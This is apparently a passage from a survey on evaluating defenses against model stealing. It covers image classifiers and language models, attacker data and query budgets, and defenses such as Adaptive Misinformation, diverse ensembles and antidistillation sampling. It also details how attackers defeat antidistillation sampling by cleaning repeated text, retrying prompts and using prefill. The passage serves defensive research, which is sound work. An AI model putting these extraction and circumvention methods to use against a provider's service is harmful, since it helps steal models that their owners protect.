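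To measure how much the theft helped the attacker, the evaluator needs a control model trained for the same task without any answers from the victim. Suppose examples from the undefended copy fool the victim 80% of the time, those from the defended copy 65%, and those from the control 60%. The theft added 20 points, and the defense removed 15 of them. Without the control, the defense would seem to have removed less than a fifth of the attacker's success. If the defended copy scored below 60%, the attacker would do better using the control, so the defense should get no credit for the drop below that level.

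The control should use the same architecture, crafting method and $\varepsilon$ as the substitute. Papernot and colleagues found that a substitute with the victim's own architecture reached 75.74% transferability, while eight others ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%, so a control with a less suitable architecture would make the theft look more useful than it was. The control's training data should be limited to what the attacker could have labeled without the victim. Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for people who lack a large labeled dataset, so a control trained on 50,000 labeled digits would be too strong a comparison for an attacker who has 150.

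One experiment by Juuti and colleagues comes close to a control, meaning a substitute trained without access to the victim. They trained a traffic sign substitute on just five photographs per class, 215 in all, with hard labels from the victim. Labeling the photographs by hand would have given much the same labels, since the victim was right about 95% of the time. The substitute agreed with the victim less than 20% of the time, but its untargeted adversarial examples fooled the victim 91% of the time. At that perturbation size, a full-scale theft could raise the success rate by at most nine percentage points, and a defense could prevent no more than that increase.

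### What fidelity on ordinary inputs misses

Most ordinary test images are probably far from any boundary between classes, so two models can agree on them even if their boundaries have different shapes. An adversarial example tests the boundary in one direction. It transfers if the victim's boundary lies in the same direction from the image and is close enough for the perturbation to cross. *Efficient Model Extraction* (2024) states that poor "boundary alignment" makes examples less likely to transfer.

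Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier that agreed with the victim far less often on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Even copies given the victim's random initialization and training order agreed with it on only 73.6% of the adversarial images. Agreement on these images, which were made with the victim's own gradient, is related to transferability but is not the same thing.

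Attacks can also rank differently on fidelity and transferability. Juuti and colleagues stole a traffic sign classifier with two attacks, one that generated queries by pushing images toward other classes and one that randomly changed their colors. The color method gave higher agreement, 62.5% compared with 47.6%, but its targeted adversarial examples transferred only 27.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the other method.

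The choice of metric affects how effective a common defense, returning only the top class, appears to be. When Juuti and colleagues trained digit substitutes on 50 images per class, hiding the probabilities cut untargeted transfer success from 65% to 48%. For traffic signs, it cut targeted success from 35% to 25%. Agreement between the substitutes and their targets changed by no more than three points in these tests, so an evaluator who measured only fidelity would have concluded that the defense did almost nothing.

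### Victims trained to resist adversarial examples

Some owners use adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. This lowers transferability without necessarily making the model harder to steal. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and attacked it with FGSM examples of the same strength, made on a substitute. The substitute misclassified 93.55% of the examples, but the victim misclassified only 1.31%. FGSM examples made with the victim's own gradient succeeded only 0.91% of the time, so a perfect copy would have done no better with that method, and the low transfer rate doesn't show that the theft failed.

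The success rate of a direct attack on the victim is therefore useful to report beside the transfer rate, though it isn't always an upper limit. When the same researchers adversarially trained the victim at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it at 0.3, examples made on the victim itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those made on the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. They explain that training against small changes flattens the victim's gradient near the training images, which weakens the direct attack but leaves the victim vulnerable to examples from a copy whose gradient is intact.

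Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) found in *Careful What You Wish For* that adversarially trained victims were, if anything, easier to copy. With 15,000 queries, a copy of an ordinary house-number classifier reached 57.17% accuracy, while copies of adversarially trained ones reached 59.36% to 65.39%. With 50,000 queries, the difference had mostly disappeared, with accuracies of 84.29% for the copy of the ordinary victim and 84.07% to 86.76% for the others. Adversarial training can therefore look like a strong defense when measured by transferability but slightly harmful when measured by the copy's accuracy.

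A thief may also want the victim's robustness, since adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Robust accuracy measures this as the share of test images that the copy still classifies correctly after someone has altered them to fool it. Khaled and colleagues report that copies inherit the victim's robustness, but their discussion suggests that they made the test examples with the victim's gradient. If so, the result may only mean that those examples transferred poorly to the copy, which could still be easy to fool with examples made using its own gradient.

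Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, argue that most attacks copy accuracy but not robustness. They stole an adversarially trained classifier of small photographs in several ways, using only hard labels and images from a different dataset. Adversarially training the copy gave it 34.22% ordinary accuracy and 22.58% robust accuracy. Another method, from *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, queries the victim with images altered to leave the copy undecided between all the classes. It raised ordinary accuracy to 43.98% but lowered robust accuracy to 15.78%. An evaluator who measured only ordinary accuracy would pick the second attack as the stronger test of a defense, even though it copied less of the robustness that the owner wanted to protect.

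Ordinary and robust accuracy don't have to trade off so sharply. Yuan and colleagues' full attack, which generates its own images, produced a copy with 77.86% ordinary accuracy and 39.51% robust accuracy, compared with 82.57% and 47.91% for the victim.

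## Specifying the attacker's data, outputs and starting model

Oliynyk and colleagues list four resources that matter for stealing an image classifier: the attacker's images, the detail in the victim model's outputs, knowledge of the victim's architecture, and access to pretrained models. Changing one of these can shift the substitute model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

### Four kinds of data

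Suppose the victim classifies the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues sort the images an attacker might send into four categories:

- Original data comes from the same distribution as the victim's training data, such as CIFAR-10 images that the owner did not use.
- Problem-domain data shows the same kinds of things but has a different distribution, such as photographs of the same ten classes from another collection.
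- Non-problem-domain data doesn't fit the task, such as photographs of house numbers.
- A data-free attacker has no real images and has to generate them.

Copies generally get worse as the attacker's data moves down this list, but unrelated photographs still work much better than random noise. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack in which the attacker chose 30,000 items from public datasets and received only the top class for each. On image tasks, the resulting copies performed on average 4.7 times as well as copies trained on uniform noise.

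Researchers disagree about the boundary between original data and problem-domain data. Suppose the owner trains the victim on half of a dataset and the attacker queries it with the other half. Some researchers call the attacker's half original data because it has the same distribution. Others reserve that term for the exact images the owner trained on, which would make the held-out half problem-domain data. Oliynyk and colleagues count it as original. This choice is more useful for testing defenses, because a defense that reacts to unfamiliar queries will not react to the held-out half.

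Supposedly unrelated attacker data often overlaps with the victim's data. Some papers remove the shared classes or images, while others keep them and report the size of the overlap. Two defense papers classify the same pair of datasets in opposite ways. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) uses CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar queries to a CIFAR-10 victim. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) uses them to represent a knowledgeable attacker, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger TinyImages collection. An evaluator should therefore name the datasets as well as the category.

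The term "data-free" is also ambiguous. Some authors use it only for attacks that involve no real images at any stage, while others include any attack that trains the substitute on generated images, even if the generator learned from real ones. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) trains its generator on unrelated photographs, such as 40 CIFAR-100 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10, but also has a version that starts from computer-drawn shapes. Oliynyk and colleagues classify both versions as data-free, but point out that an attacker who has photographs for the generator could also send them to the victim. Evaluations can avoid this ambiguity by listing every dataset used in the attack, including those used to train a downloaded generator.

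### Outputs, architecture and pretraining

Attackers can usually make better copies when the target model returns more detailed answers. According to *Attackers Can Do Better*, every paper that compared soft labels with hard ones found that soft labels work better. Some services also return explanations, such as a map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, and these can help the attacker further.

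The benefit of soft labels depends on the attacker's data. In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) stole a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images. The copy was 53.0% accurate with soft labels but only 28.5% accurate with hard ones. When they stole a clothing classifier with altered versions of in-distribution images, the copy was 73.3% accurate with soft labels and 71.0% with hard ones. This is probably because an unfamiliar image belongs to none of the victim's classes, so the top class means little, while the probabilities still show what the image resembles.

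An attacker who knows the victim's architecture can use the same one for the substitute. This tends to raise transferability, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Most studies concluded that the substitute should be at least as complex as the victim, but a few found that more complex substitutes did worse.

An attacker who starts from a pretrained model needs fewer answers from the victim, because the model has already learned general visual features from another dataset, often ImageNet. The advantage can be larger if the pretraining data overlaps with the victim's training data. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues analyzed, 29 don't report the substitute's starting weights. Of the other 18, nine train the substitute from scratch, seven use pretrained weights and two try both.

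### Few published attacks are comparable

Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers by the four kinds of data, three kinds of output (hard labels, soft labels and explanations) and whether the substitute had the victim's architecture. This gives 24 combinations, and they argue that only attacks in the same combination can be compared fairly. The most common combination, unrelated images with hard labels and a different architecture, contains at most 11 papers, including two that leave the architecture unclear. A quarter of the combinations contain no papers, and more than half contain three or fewer. The analysis leaves out pretraining because so few papers report it. Including it would spread the same papers across twice as many combinations.

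None of the papers combines explanations with problem-domain or unrelated images, so the owner of a service that returns explanations would have to design such an attack from scratch to test a defense against it. Problem-domain data is the least-studied kind, although Oliynyk and colleagues think it may be the most practical for attacking image classifiers.

### Which resources matter most

*Attackers Can Do Better* reports experiments that vary these resources on a single task. The researchers trained three CIFAR-10 victims and made 180 substitutes of each, always with hard labels. They used CIFAR-10 images as original data, CINIC-10 (another dataset with the same ten classes) as problem-domain data, and images generated by Stable Diffusion for the data-free attack. The table shows the accuracy and fidelity of one set of substitutes on the CIFAR-10 test images. Their victim was a ResNet-34,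 a standard 34-layer image network, trained from scratch to 93.6% accuracy, and the substitutes were smaller ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% / 82.5% | 71.3% / 71.5% | 66.1% / 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% / 88.5% | 82.2% / 82.2% | 69.4% / 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% / 91.0% | 84.8% / 84.7% | 73.7% / 73.4% |
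| 20,000 | 93.4% / 92.4% | 87.3% / 87.5% | 76.3% / 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% / 93.4% | 89.4% / 89.6% | 77.1% / 77.3% |

The attacker made a better copy with 1,000 original images than with 45,000 generated ones. CINIC-10 was a workable replacement for the original data, but the attacker needed 5,000 CINIC-10 images to match 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and 45,000 to match 5,000.

Knowing the victim's architecture mattered less than many papers had assumed. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries to this ResNet-34 victim, a ResNet-18 copy was 82.3% accurate and a ResNet-34 copy was 79.4% accurate. The ResNet-34 copy was clearly more accurate only from 20,000 queries, and even then the two had almost the same fidelity. The paper recommends choosing an architecture that suits the amount and complexity of the attacker's data, regardless of the victim's architecture.

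Data-free attacks also turned out to need far fewer queries than the millions that earlier papers used. The researchers reached 78.5% accuracy with 10,000 queries by using the half-trained substitute to choose which generated images to send. The two earlier hard-label attacks that did clearly better, at 84.5% and 87.9%, each used 8 million queries against a slightly more accurate victim. The reduction in queries relied on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a large number of real images.

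The victim's accuracy mattered more than earlier work had recognized. When copy and victim had the same architecture and the attacker had 45,000 original images, the copies matched 95% to 98% of the victims' right answers but only 21% to 51% of their wrong ones. A more accurate victim therefore tends to be easier to copy with high fidelity. Fidelity can still exceed the victim's accuracy, although the paper calls that accuracy a limit. One of the paper's own copies had 91.95% fidelity to a victim with 91.76% accuracy, and the clothing copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained also agreed with their victim more often than the victim was right. If a defense requires the owner to retrain the victim, and the retrained victim makes more mistakes, fidelity may fall even though the defense has done nothing to hinder copying.

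Pretraining probably had the largest effect when queries were scarce. The researchers stole SimpleNet, a small network, by querying it with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A copy with the SimpleNet architecture, trained from scratch, was 50.3% accurate, while a copy built from a pretrained ResNet-18 was 82.2% accurate. At 45,000 queries, the gap had narrowed from 32 points to five. The copies also differed in architecture, so the experiment can't separate that effect from pretraining. However, an architecture too small for the task would not explain why the gap narrowed with more data.

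The attack also worked better when the copy and the victim were both pretrained or both trained from scratch. A SimpleNet copy trained from scratch on 45,000 generated images agreed with the from-scratch ResNet-34 on 68.3% of test images, but with a pretrained ResNet-34 on only 51.0%. Earlier work had found pretrained victims easier to steal, but its copies were all pretrained too. An owner can't rely on either pretraining or training from scratch for protection, because the attacker can try copies of both kinds.

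All these results come from one ten-class task. ImageNet contains many photographs of animals and vehicles, so pretraining on it may help an attacker much less when the victim model was trained on medical scans.

An attacker without access to the original data can badly misjudge how well the copy performs. Copies trained on generated images scored at least 93% on the attacker's own held-out generated images, but only 66% to 79% on real test images. When the attacker used CINIC-10, copies scored higher on the real test images than on the attacker's own. Evaluators should measure the final score on data like the victim's, but let the attacker tune the copy only on data the attacker is assumed to have.

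### Defenses that mislead unfamiliar queries

Some defenses work only if the attacker lacks good data. Kariyappa and Qureshi observed that common attacks send many images unlike the victim's training data, and that the victim is usually less confident about such images. Their defense, Adaptive Misinformation, gives wrong answers to queries that look unfamiliar:

1. The owner trains the victim on its normal data and also on a set of outliers, for which the desired output is an equal probability for every class. This teaches the victim to be unsure about unfamiliar images.
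2. The owner trains a second model, the misinformation model, to give a low probability to the correct class.
3. For each query, the service compares the victim's highest class probability, $y_{\max}$, with a threshold $\tau$.
4. The service releases a mixture of the clean output $p(x)$ and the misinformation model's output $w(x)$:

$$p'(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\, w(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu (y_{\max} - \tau)}}$$

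Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, so the mixture changes abruptly when the victim's confidence crosses $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.9, a query on which the victim is 91% confident gets an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005, and the released output is practically the clean one. At 89% confidence, it is almost entirely misinformation.

The defense treats an attacker with in-distribution images the same as a customer. If the threshold wrongly flags 1% of familiar images, about 1% of the answers each of them receives are misleading. The owner can't corrupt more of this attacker's labels without also corrupting more of the customers' answers.

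Kariyappa and Qureshi state that their attacker is short of data. In one test, the attacker queried a classifier for 17 kinds of flowers with ImageNet photographs. The copy was 14.3% accurate under their defense, Adaptive Misinformation, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defense that alters every answer. The victim's accuracy was about 91% under both defenses, down from 98.2% without one. A second attack started with 150 in-distribution images and generated the rest by altering them. When this attacker trained only on the top class from each answer, Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better.

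Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi's later defense, the Ensemble of Diverse Models, misleads the attacker without altering any model's output. The owner trains five models together with two aims. Each model should classify the normal training data correctly, and the models should disagree about a set of outliers. To make them disagree, the owner minimizes a diversity loss on each outlier:

$$\text{DivLoss} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(y_a, y_b)\big)$$

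Here $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the probability vectors from two of the models, and their cosine is close to 1 when they are nearly the same. The pairs with the most similar outputs add the most to the loss, so training makes those outputs less similar.

Only one of the five models answers each query. A small separate network, trained on a secret task, chooses the model, and it tends to choose the same one for slightly altered versions of an image. All five models usually classify familiar images correctly, so the choice hardly matters for those. But if an attacker sends pictures of kitchens to a flower classifier, one model might label a kitchen a tulip and another might label a similar kitchen a daisy. A copy trained on such answers has no consistent pattern to learn.

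The table shows the accuracy of soft-label copies without and with this defense. The attacker's queries were images from another dataset in one attack and altered versions of a small set of in-distribution images in the other.

| Victim's task | Images from another dataset | Altered in-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.2% → 51.3% | 88.5% → 79.0% |
| Clothing | 34.8% → 15.3% | 73.3% → 72.3% |
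| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% → 68.5% | 22.0% → 22.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% → 41.2% | 4.1% → 3.7% |
| Flowers | 69.9% → 30.2% | 11.8% → 11.4% |

An attacker would use whichever attack works best, and judged that way, the defense looks weaker on the simpler tasks. For clothing, the best attack uses altered in-distribution images, and the defense lowers its result by only one point. For digits, the attacker's best copy falls from 90.2% to 79.0%, a loss of 11 points instead of the 39 in the first column. On the last three tasks, the in-distribution attack produced poor copies even without the defense, so those results don't show whether the defense could stop a competent attack with in-distribution data. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest that altered in-distribution images may not trigger large disagreements between the models.

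### What happens with closer data

Khaled and colleagues tested Adaptive Misinformation separately while developing their own defense. They capped how far it could change the probabilities and how much it could raise the victim's error. They report the copy's error rate, so a higher number means better protection.

| Attacker's images | Victim's task | Copy's error, no defense | Victim's error up by at most 1 point | Victim's error up by at most 5 points |
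|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 18.0% | 19.9% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 56.9% | 59.8% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 7.2% | 12.0% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 30.9% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Everyday objects | Bird species | 61.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

When the attacker's images came from the same larger collection as the victim's, the defense added only two or three points to the copy's error at the setting where the defender gave up less. With unrelated images, it added more than 27 points for house numbers and birds, but only five for traffic signs. Unfamiliar queries seem to be needed for a large effect, but they don't guarantee one. The two CIFAR datasets have different classes, so even the closest attacker in this test had no truly in-distribution images.

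Customers' images can also be unfamiliar to the model. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a plain confidence threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 34% of an attacker's CIFAR-100 images. When they assumed that customers send photographs from STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, a threshold that accepted 95% of the customers' images accepted 58% of the attacker's. Adaptive Misinformation also relies on confidence, although its training on outliers should make confidence a clearer signal.

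Mei and colleagues propose a defense that judges accounts instead of single images. It compares the last 16 or 32 queries from an account with the training data, using the victim model's internal features, and returns random labels if the difference is too large. The defense depends on attackers' queries, as a group, differing more from the training data than customers' queries do, though some of them can resemble it.

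Mei and colleagues also tested an attacker who mixes in some in-distribution images to look like a customer. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images spread among CIFAR-100 images, the copy was 89.4% accurate without the defense and 27.5% accurate with it. A copy trained only on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images was 70.5% accurate. They count this as a success because adding the CIFAR-100 images no longer helps the attacker. But the attacker can still get the 70.5% copy by leaving out the CIFAR-100 images, so the defense lowers the accuracy available to this attacker by about 19 points rather than 62.

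### Weak attackers or strong ones

Mei and colleagues defend the assumption of scarce data by arguing that an attacker with enough in-distribution images could train a comparable model without stealing. If so, the model's owner loses nothing of value when a defense fails against such an attacker. Weak attackers are also worth studying because, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, an attack that needs little knowledge is a greater threat. It works even against a service that reveals little about its model and data.

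The argument that well-supplied attackers have no need to steal is weaker when images are easy to get but labels are not. *Attackers Can Do Better* reached 89% accuracy with 5,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and a pretrained network. Those images show things like cats and trucks, which almost anyone could label, so the victim's outputs save the attacker little work. Medical scans may each need a specialist to label them. An attacker with thousands of unlabeled scans would therefore have a good reason to query the victim, and every query would resemble the victim's usual inputs.

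Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing defenses against strong attackers to estimate the worst case. *MISLEADER* (2025) criticizes existing defenses for assuming that attackers send out-of-distribution queries. It proposes a defense that doesn't rely on this assumption and uses an ensemble of differently built models distilled from the original. *Attackers Can Do Better* argues for considering attackers of intermediate strength. Ordinary photographs are widely available, so problem-domain data is a realistic choice for an attacker. A detector that flagged such data would also flag many customers.

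An evaluator can test the same defense against attackers with unrelated, problem-domain and original images, try each with a pretrained and an untrained starting model, and report the scores with the defense off and on side by side. The attacker with original images should also be allowed to use the weaker attacks. If the defense works only against attackers with unrelated images, the owner needs a specific reason to think that attackers can't get images closer to the originals. The owner might have such a reason if the training data are private medical records, but not if they are photographs of cats and trucks.

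## Setting the query budget and the interface

The query budget is the total number of queries to the victim that an evaluator allows the attacker. It can be very different from the number the attack needs. Suppose the evaluator allows 50,000 queries, but the substitute stops improving after 20,000. If a defense raises the number needed to 40,000, a test at 50,000 queries will show no effect and a test at 20,000 will show a clear one. Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, and argue for keeping them separate because the budget depends on outside limits (the provider's caps, the attacker's money, a detector that closes the account) and the number needed depends on the attack.

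### Counting and pricing queries

The query count should include every call the attacker makes to the victim model. Some attackers also use the victim model to label a validation set for tuning the substitute, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting those calls too.

A raw query count doesn't reflect how hard the victim is to copy. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber therefore suggest dividing the number of queries by the victim's number of parameters. This ratio works well for attacks that recover the weights directly, because each weight is an unknown to solve for. The direct attack by Jagielski and colleagues took about 12 queries per parameter on networks with 12,500 and 100,000 parameters. The attack by Ito and colleagues, which uses only the top class, took more than 350,000 queries per parameter.

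The ratio of queries to parameters is less informative when the attacker trains a substitute model. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so copying one with 45,000 queries takes roughly one query per 470 parameters. A network twice as large that does the same task may not take twice as many queries to imitate. If it takes the same number, the ratio makes the attack look twice as efficient. For these attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues instead divide the number of queries by the number of examples in the victim's training set. In most of the papers they reviewed, attackers used up to 50,000 queries, or between 0.01 and 1 per training example. Data-free attacks that used millions of queries used at least 100 per training example.

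A query budget is easier to interpret when it is stated in money. Tramèr and colleagues recorded a price of $0.0001 per prediction at Amazon in 2016. At that price, 50,000 queries cost $5 and 8 million cost $800. The attacker also pays for training the substitute and searching for a suitable architecture. Language model providers usually charge by the token, so an evaluator should report the length of the answers as well as their number.

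Some defenses only increase the computation an attacker must do. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that makes users complete a computation before they can read a prediction, with harder computations for queries that reveal more about the model. The paper reports that this raises an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 times and a regular user's by up to two times. The predictions don't change, so plotting the substitute's accuracy against the number of queries would show no effect. An attacker whose queries resemble a regular user's would presumably have to do about as much computation as that user.

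### The query multiplier

Most evaluations fix the budget and report how far the substitute's score falls. An evaluator can also fix the score and ask how many more queries the attacker needs to reach it. If $n_0(s)$ is the number of queries that produces a substitute with score $s$ when the defense is off, and $n_1(s)$ is the number when it is on, the query multiplier is

$$k(s) = \frac{n_1(s)}{n_0(s)}.$$

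Measuring it takes two learning curves, each showing the substitute's score at several budgets. Here is an invented pair:

| Queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, defense off | 70% | 76% | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Accuracy, defense on | 59% | 67% | 73% | 78% | 80% |

An attacker who wants 80% accuracy needs 20,000 queries with the defense off and 100,000 with it on, so the multiplier is 5. For 70% accuracy, the attacker needs 5,000 queries with the defense off. With it on, 70% is halfway between the scores at 10,000 and 20,000 queries. Learning curves are usually closer to straight lines when the number of queries is on a logarithmic scale, so a reasonable estimate is $10{,}000 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 14,100 queries, which makes the multiplier 2.8. For 84%, the evaluator can only say that the multiplier is more than 2, because the substitute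 trained with the defense on never reached that accuracy.

The same defense has a different multiplier at each score, so the evaluator has to state which score the attacker wants. The estimate is also sensitive to noise where the curves are flat. If the last two defended scores were each one point higher, the attacker would reach 80% at about 71,000 queries and the multiplier would drop from 5 to 3.5. Repeating the training runs and reporting a range helps show this uncertainty.

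Converting a multiplier into money is easy. At Amazon's old price, the 80,000 extra queries in the example cost $8, too little to deter an attacker. A multiplier of 5 matters much more if the provider caps each user at 30,000 queries and the attacker can't open more accounts. If the defended curve levels off below the score the attacker wants, no budget is large enough, and the defense limits the quality of the copy instead of just raising its price.

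### Separating calls from prompts

The example also assumes that an attacker who can send 100,000 queries has 100,000 different inputs. Libon and colleagues instead describe an attacker of a language model by a query budget $Q$, a data budget $D$ (the number of distinct prompts available) and an interface profile $P$. If $Q$ is larger than $D$, the attacker can send some prompts several times, and if $Q$ is smaller, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send.

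Separate budgets for prompts and calls are useful because the two have different prices. Suppose it costs $1 to write a good prompt and one cent to send it. Sending 5,000 prompts once each costs $5,050, and sending them twice each costs $5,100. Sending 10,000 prompts once each also takes 10,000 calls but costs $10,100. A defense that the attacker can defeat by resending the same prompts is therefore much weaker than one that forces the attacker to find new ones, even if both have a query multiplier of 2.

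An experiment with image classifiers shows how a conclusion can depend on which budget the evaluator holds fixed. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to a victim model's internal representation of each input so that the owner can later identify copies. An attacker can try to remove the noise by sending each input several times and averaging the answers. With the number of calls fixed, the copy was 73.0% accurate when the attacker sent each input once, 51.3% at twice each, and 17.2% at ten times each. Shen and colleagues conclude that such attacks are inherently inefficient. But because the number of calls was fixed, an attacker who sent each input ten times could use only a tenth as many inputs. The experiment doesn't test an attacker who has run out of inputs but still has calls left, and who therefore loses nothing by repeating.

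### What the interface lets through

The interface profile covers everything about the service that affects what an attacker can send and receive. Libon and colleagues divide it into three stages for language models, and these stages can also describe an image classifier.

| Stage | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can send | Prompts, system prompts, sampling settings such as temperature, the opening words of the answer, earlier turns of a conversation | Ordinary image files, or arbitrary numbers |
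| What the provider does before release | Filtering, cutting off long answers, summarizing the reasoning | Rounding the probabilities |
| What the user receives | Text, token probabilities, tool calls | The top class, all the probabilities, explanations |

Some of these steps also act as defenses. A provider might summarize a model's reasoning to return answers faster, but the summary also gives an attacker less to train on. An evaluator should describe how each step changes the data an attacker can collect, whatever the provider's reason for it.

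Interfaces differ between providers and change over time. Libon and colleagues recommend retesting a defense whenever the interface changes, and they use prefill, a feature that lets users supply the opening words of an answer, to show why. DeepSeek's API offers prefill. Anthropic offered it on earlier Claude models but removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### How antidistillation sampling works

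Libon and colleagues tested their framework on antidistillation sampling, a defense designed to protect reasoning models (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, *Antidistillation Sampling*, 2025). The defense shifts the victim model's sampling toward tokens that should make a substitute model worse if the attacker trains on them.

The owner doesn't know what model the attacker will train, so a small open model, the proxy, takes its place. The owner also picks a task to protect, such as solving math problems, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly the proxy does on it. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights. Training the proxy on a token $t$ makes that token more likely, which means moving the weights a small step $\eta$ along the gradient of $\log p(t;\theta)$. The harm done by the token is the resulting change in the loss:

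$$\Delta(t) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla \log p(t;\theta)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

A positive $\Delta(t)$ means training on the token would make the proxy worse at the task. Computing this directly would be far too slow, because for every word of the answer, the owner would have to try a training step for each token in the vocabulary and measure the loss again each time.

Savani and colleagues avoid this with a symmetry. For a small step, $\Delta(t)$ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, $\nabla \ell(\theta)$ and $\nabla \log p(t;\theta)$. The same inner product gives the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the weights move in the direction that increases the loss. The owner can therefore proceed as follows:

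1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ once, before serving any users.
2. Make a second copy of the proxy with weights $\theta + \epsilon g$, where $\epsilon$ is tiny. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. At each word of an answer, run both copies on the text so far and compare the probabilities they give to every possible next token:

$$\hat\Delta(t) = \frac{\log p(t;\theta + \epsilon g) - \log p(t;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

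4. Add this to the victim's own log-probabilities and draw the next token from the result:

$$\tilde p(t) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{victim}}(t) + \lambda \hat\Delta(t)\right)$$

In effect, the defense favors the tokens that a slightly damaged student would be more likely to generate. Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. At $\lambda = 0$ the victim answers normally.

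The effect of the adjustment depends on how concentrated the victim's probabilities are. Suppose the temperature is 1, the victim gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the defense subtracts 0.5 from the first token's log-probability and adds 0.5 to the second's. The first falls to 38% and the second rises to 52%, so the second token becomes the most likely. If the original probabilities were 98%, 1% and 1%, the same adjustment would leave the first token at 96%.

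Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model as the victim, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the substitute. The proxy and the substitute came from different families, so the defense didn't depend on guessing the attacker's model exactly. The baseline was raising the temperature, which also makes the victim's answers worse as training data. Raising it enough to push the substitute below its score before distillation reduced the victim's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the victim was still 70% accurate when the substitute fell below that score.

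Accuracy does not capture all of the damage to the text. In one of their examples, a victim with 70.8% accuracy began its answer to a problem about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" many times and refusing to help, then solved the problem correctly.

### Five thousand prompts, several attackers

Libon and colleagues repeated this experiment with the same three models. Their data budget was 5,231 prompts, or 70% of the training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They concentrated on five strengths at which the victim kept at least 70% accuracy, down from about 90%. (These correspond to values of $\lambda$ up to 0.107. In the example with the painter, $\lambda$ was 0.0036 at about the same accuracy, so the victim's accuracy is a better label for the strength of the defense than $\lambda$ is.)

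They then changed what the attacker could do:

| Attacker | Calls | Effect on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Sends each prompt once and trains on the raw answers | 5,231 | At the stronger settings, worse than before distillation |
| Also deletes repeated text | 5,231 | Better than before distillation at all five settings |
| Also asks again after wrong answers | 10,462 or more | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
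| Also makes every answer begin with "First" | Up to 20,924 | Almost full recovery at all five settings |

Deleting repeated text worked because the defense often makes the victim get stuck repeating itself. In one answer, the victim solved the problem and then wrote "xD" on line after line. The attacker's script shortens any run of five or more identical characters to one, removes identical consecutive lines and keeps one copy of each repeated phrase. This requires no extra calls. The attacker doesn't need to know about the defense either, because anyone who looked at the data would notice the repetition.

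Other kinds of clean-up had mixed results. Adding phrases such as "let me think" or discarding answers with the wrong result had little effect, and removing tokens to which the substitute assigned low probability made the results worse. Having another language model mark the nonsense tokens for deletion and then removing repetitions worked best. With both steps, the substitute's accuracy fell by only about as much as the victim's, so the defense no longer harmed the attacker more than it harmed the customers.

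Retrying prompts didn't help when the total was fixed at 5,231 calls, because each retry meant leaving out another prompt. It also did little harm, unlike in the classifier experiment by Shen and colleagues, probably because the attacker retried only the prompts that had gone wrong and the substitute model could already do some math.

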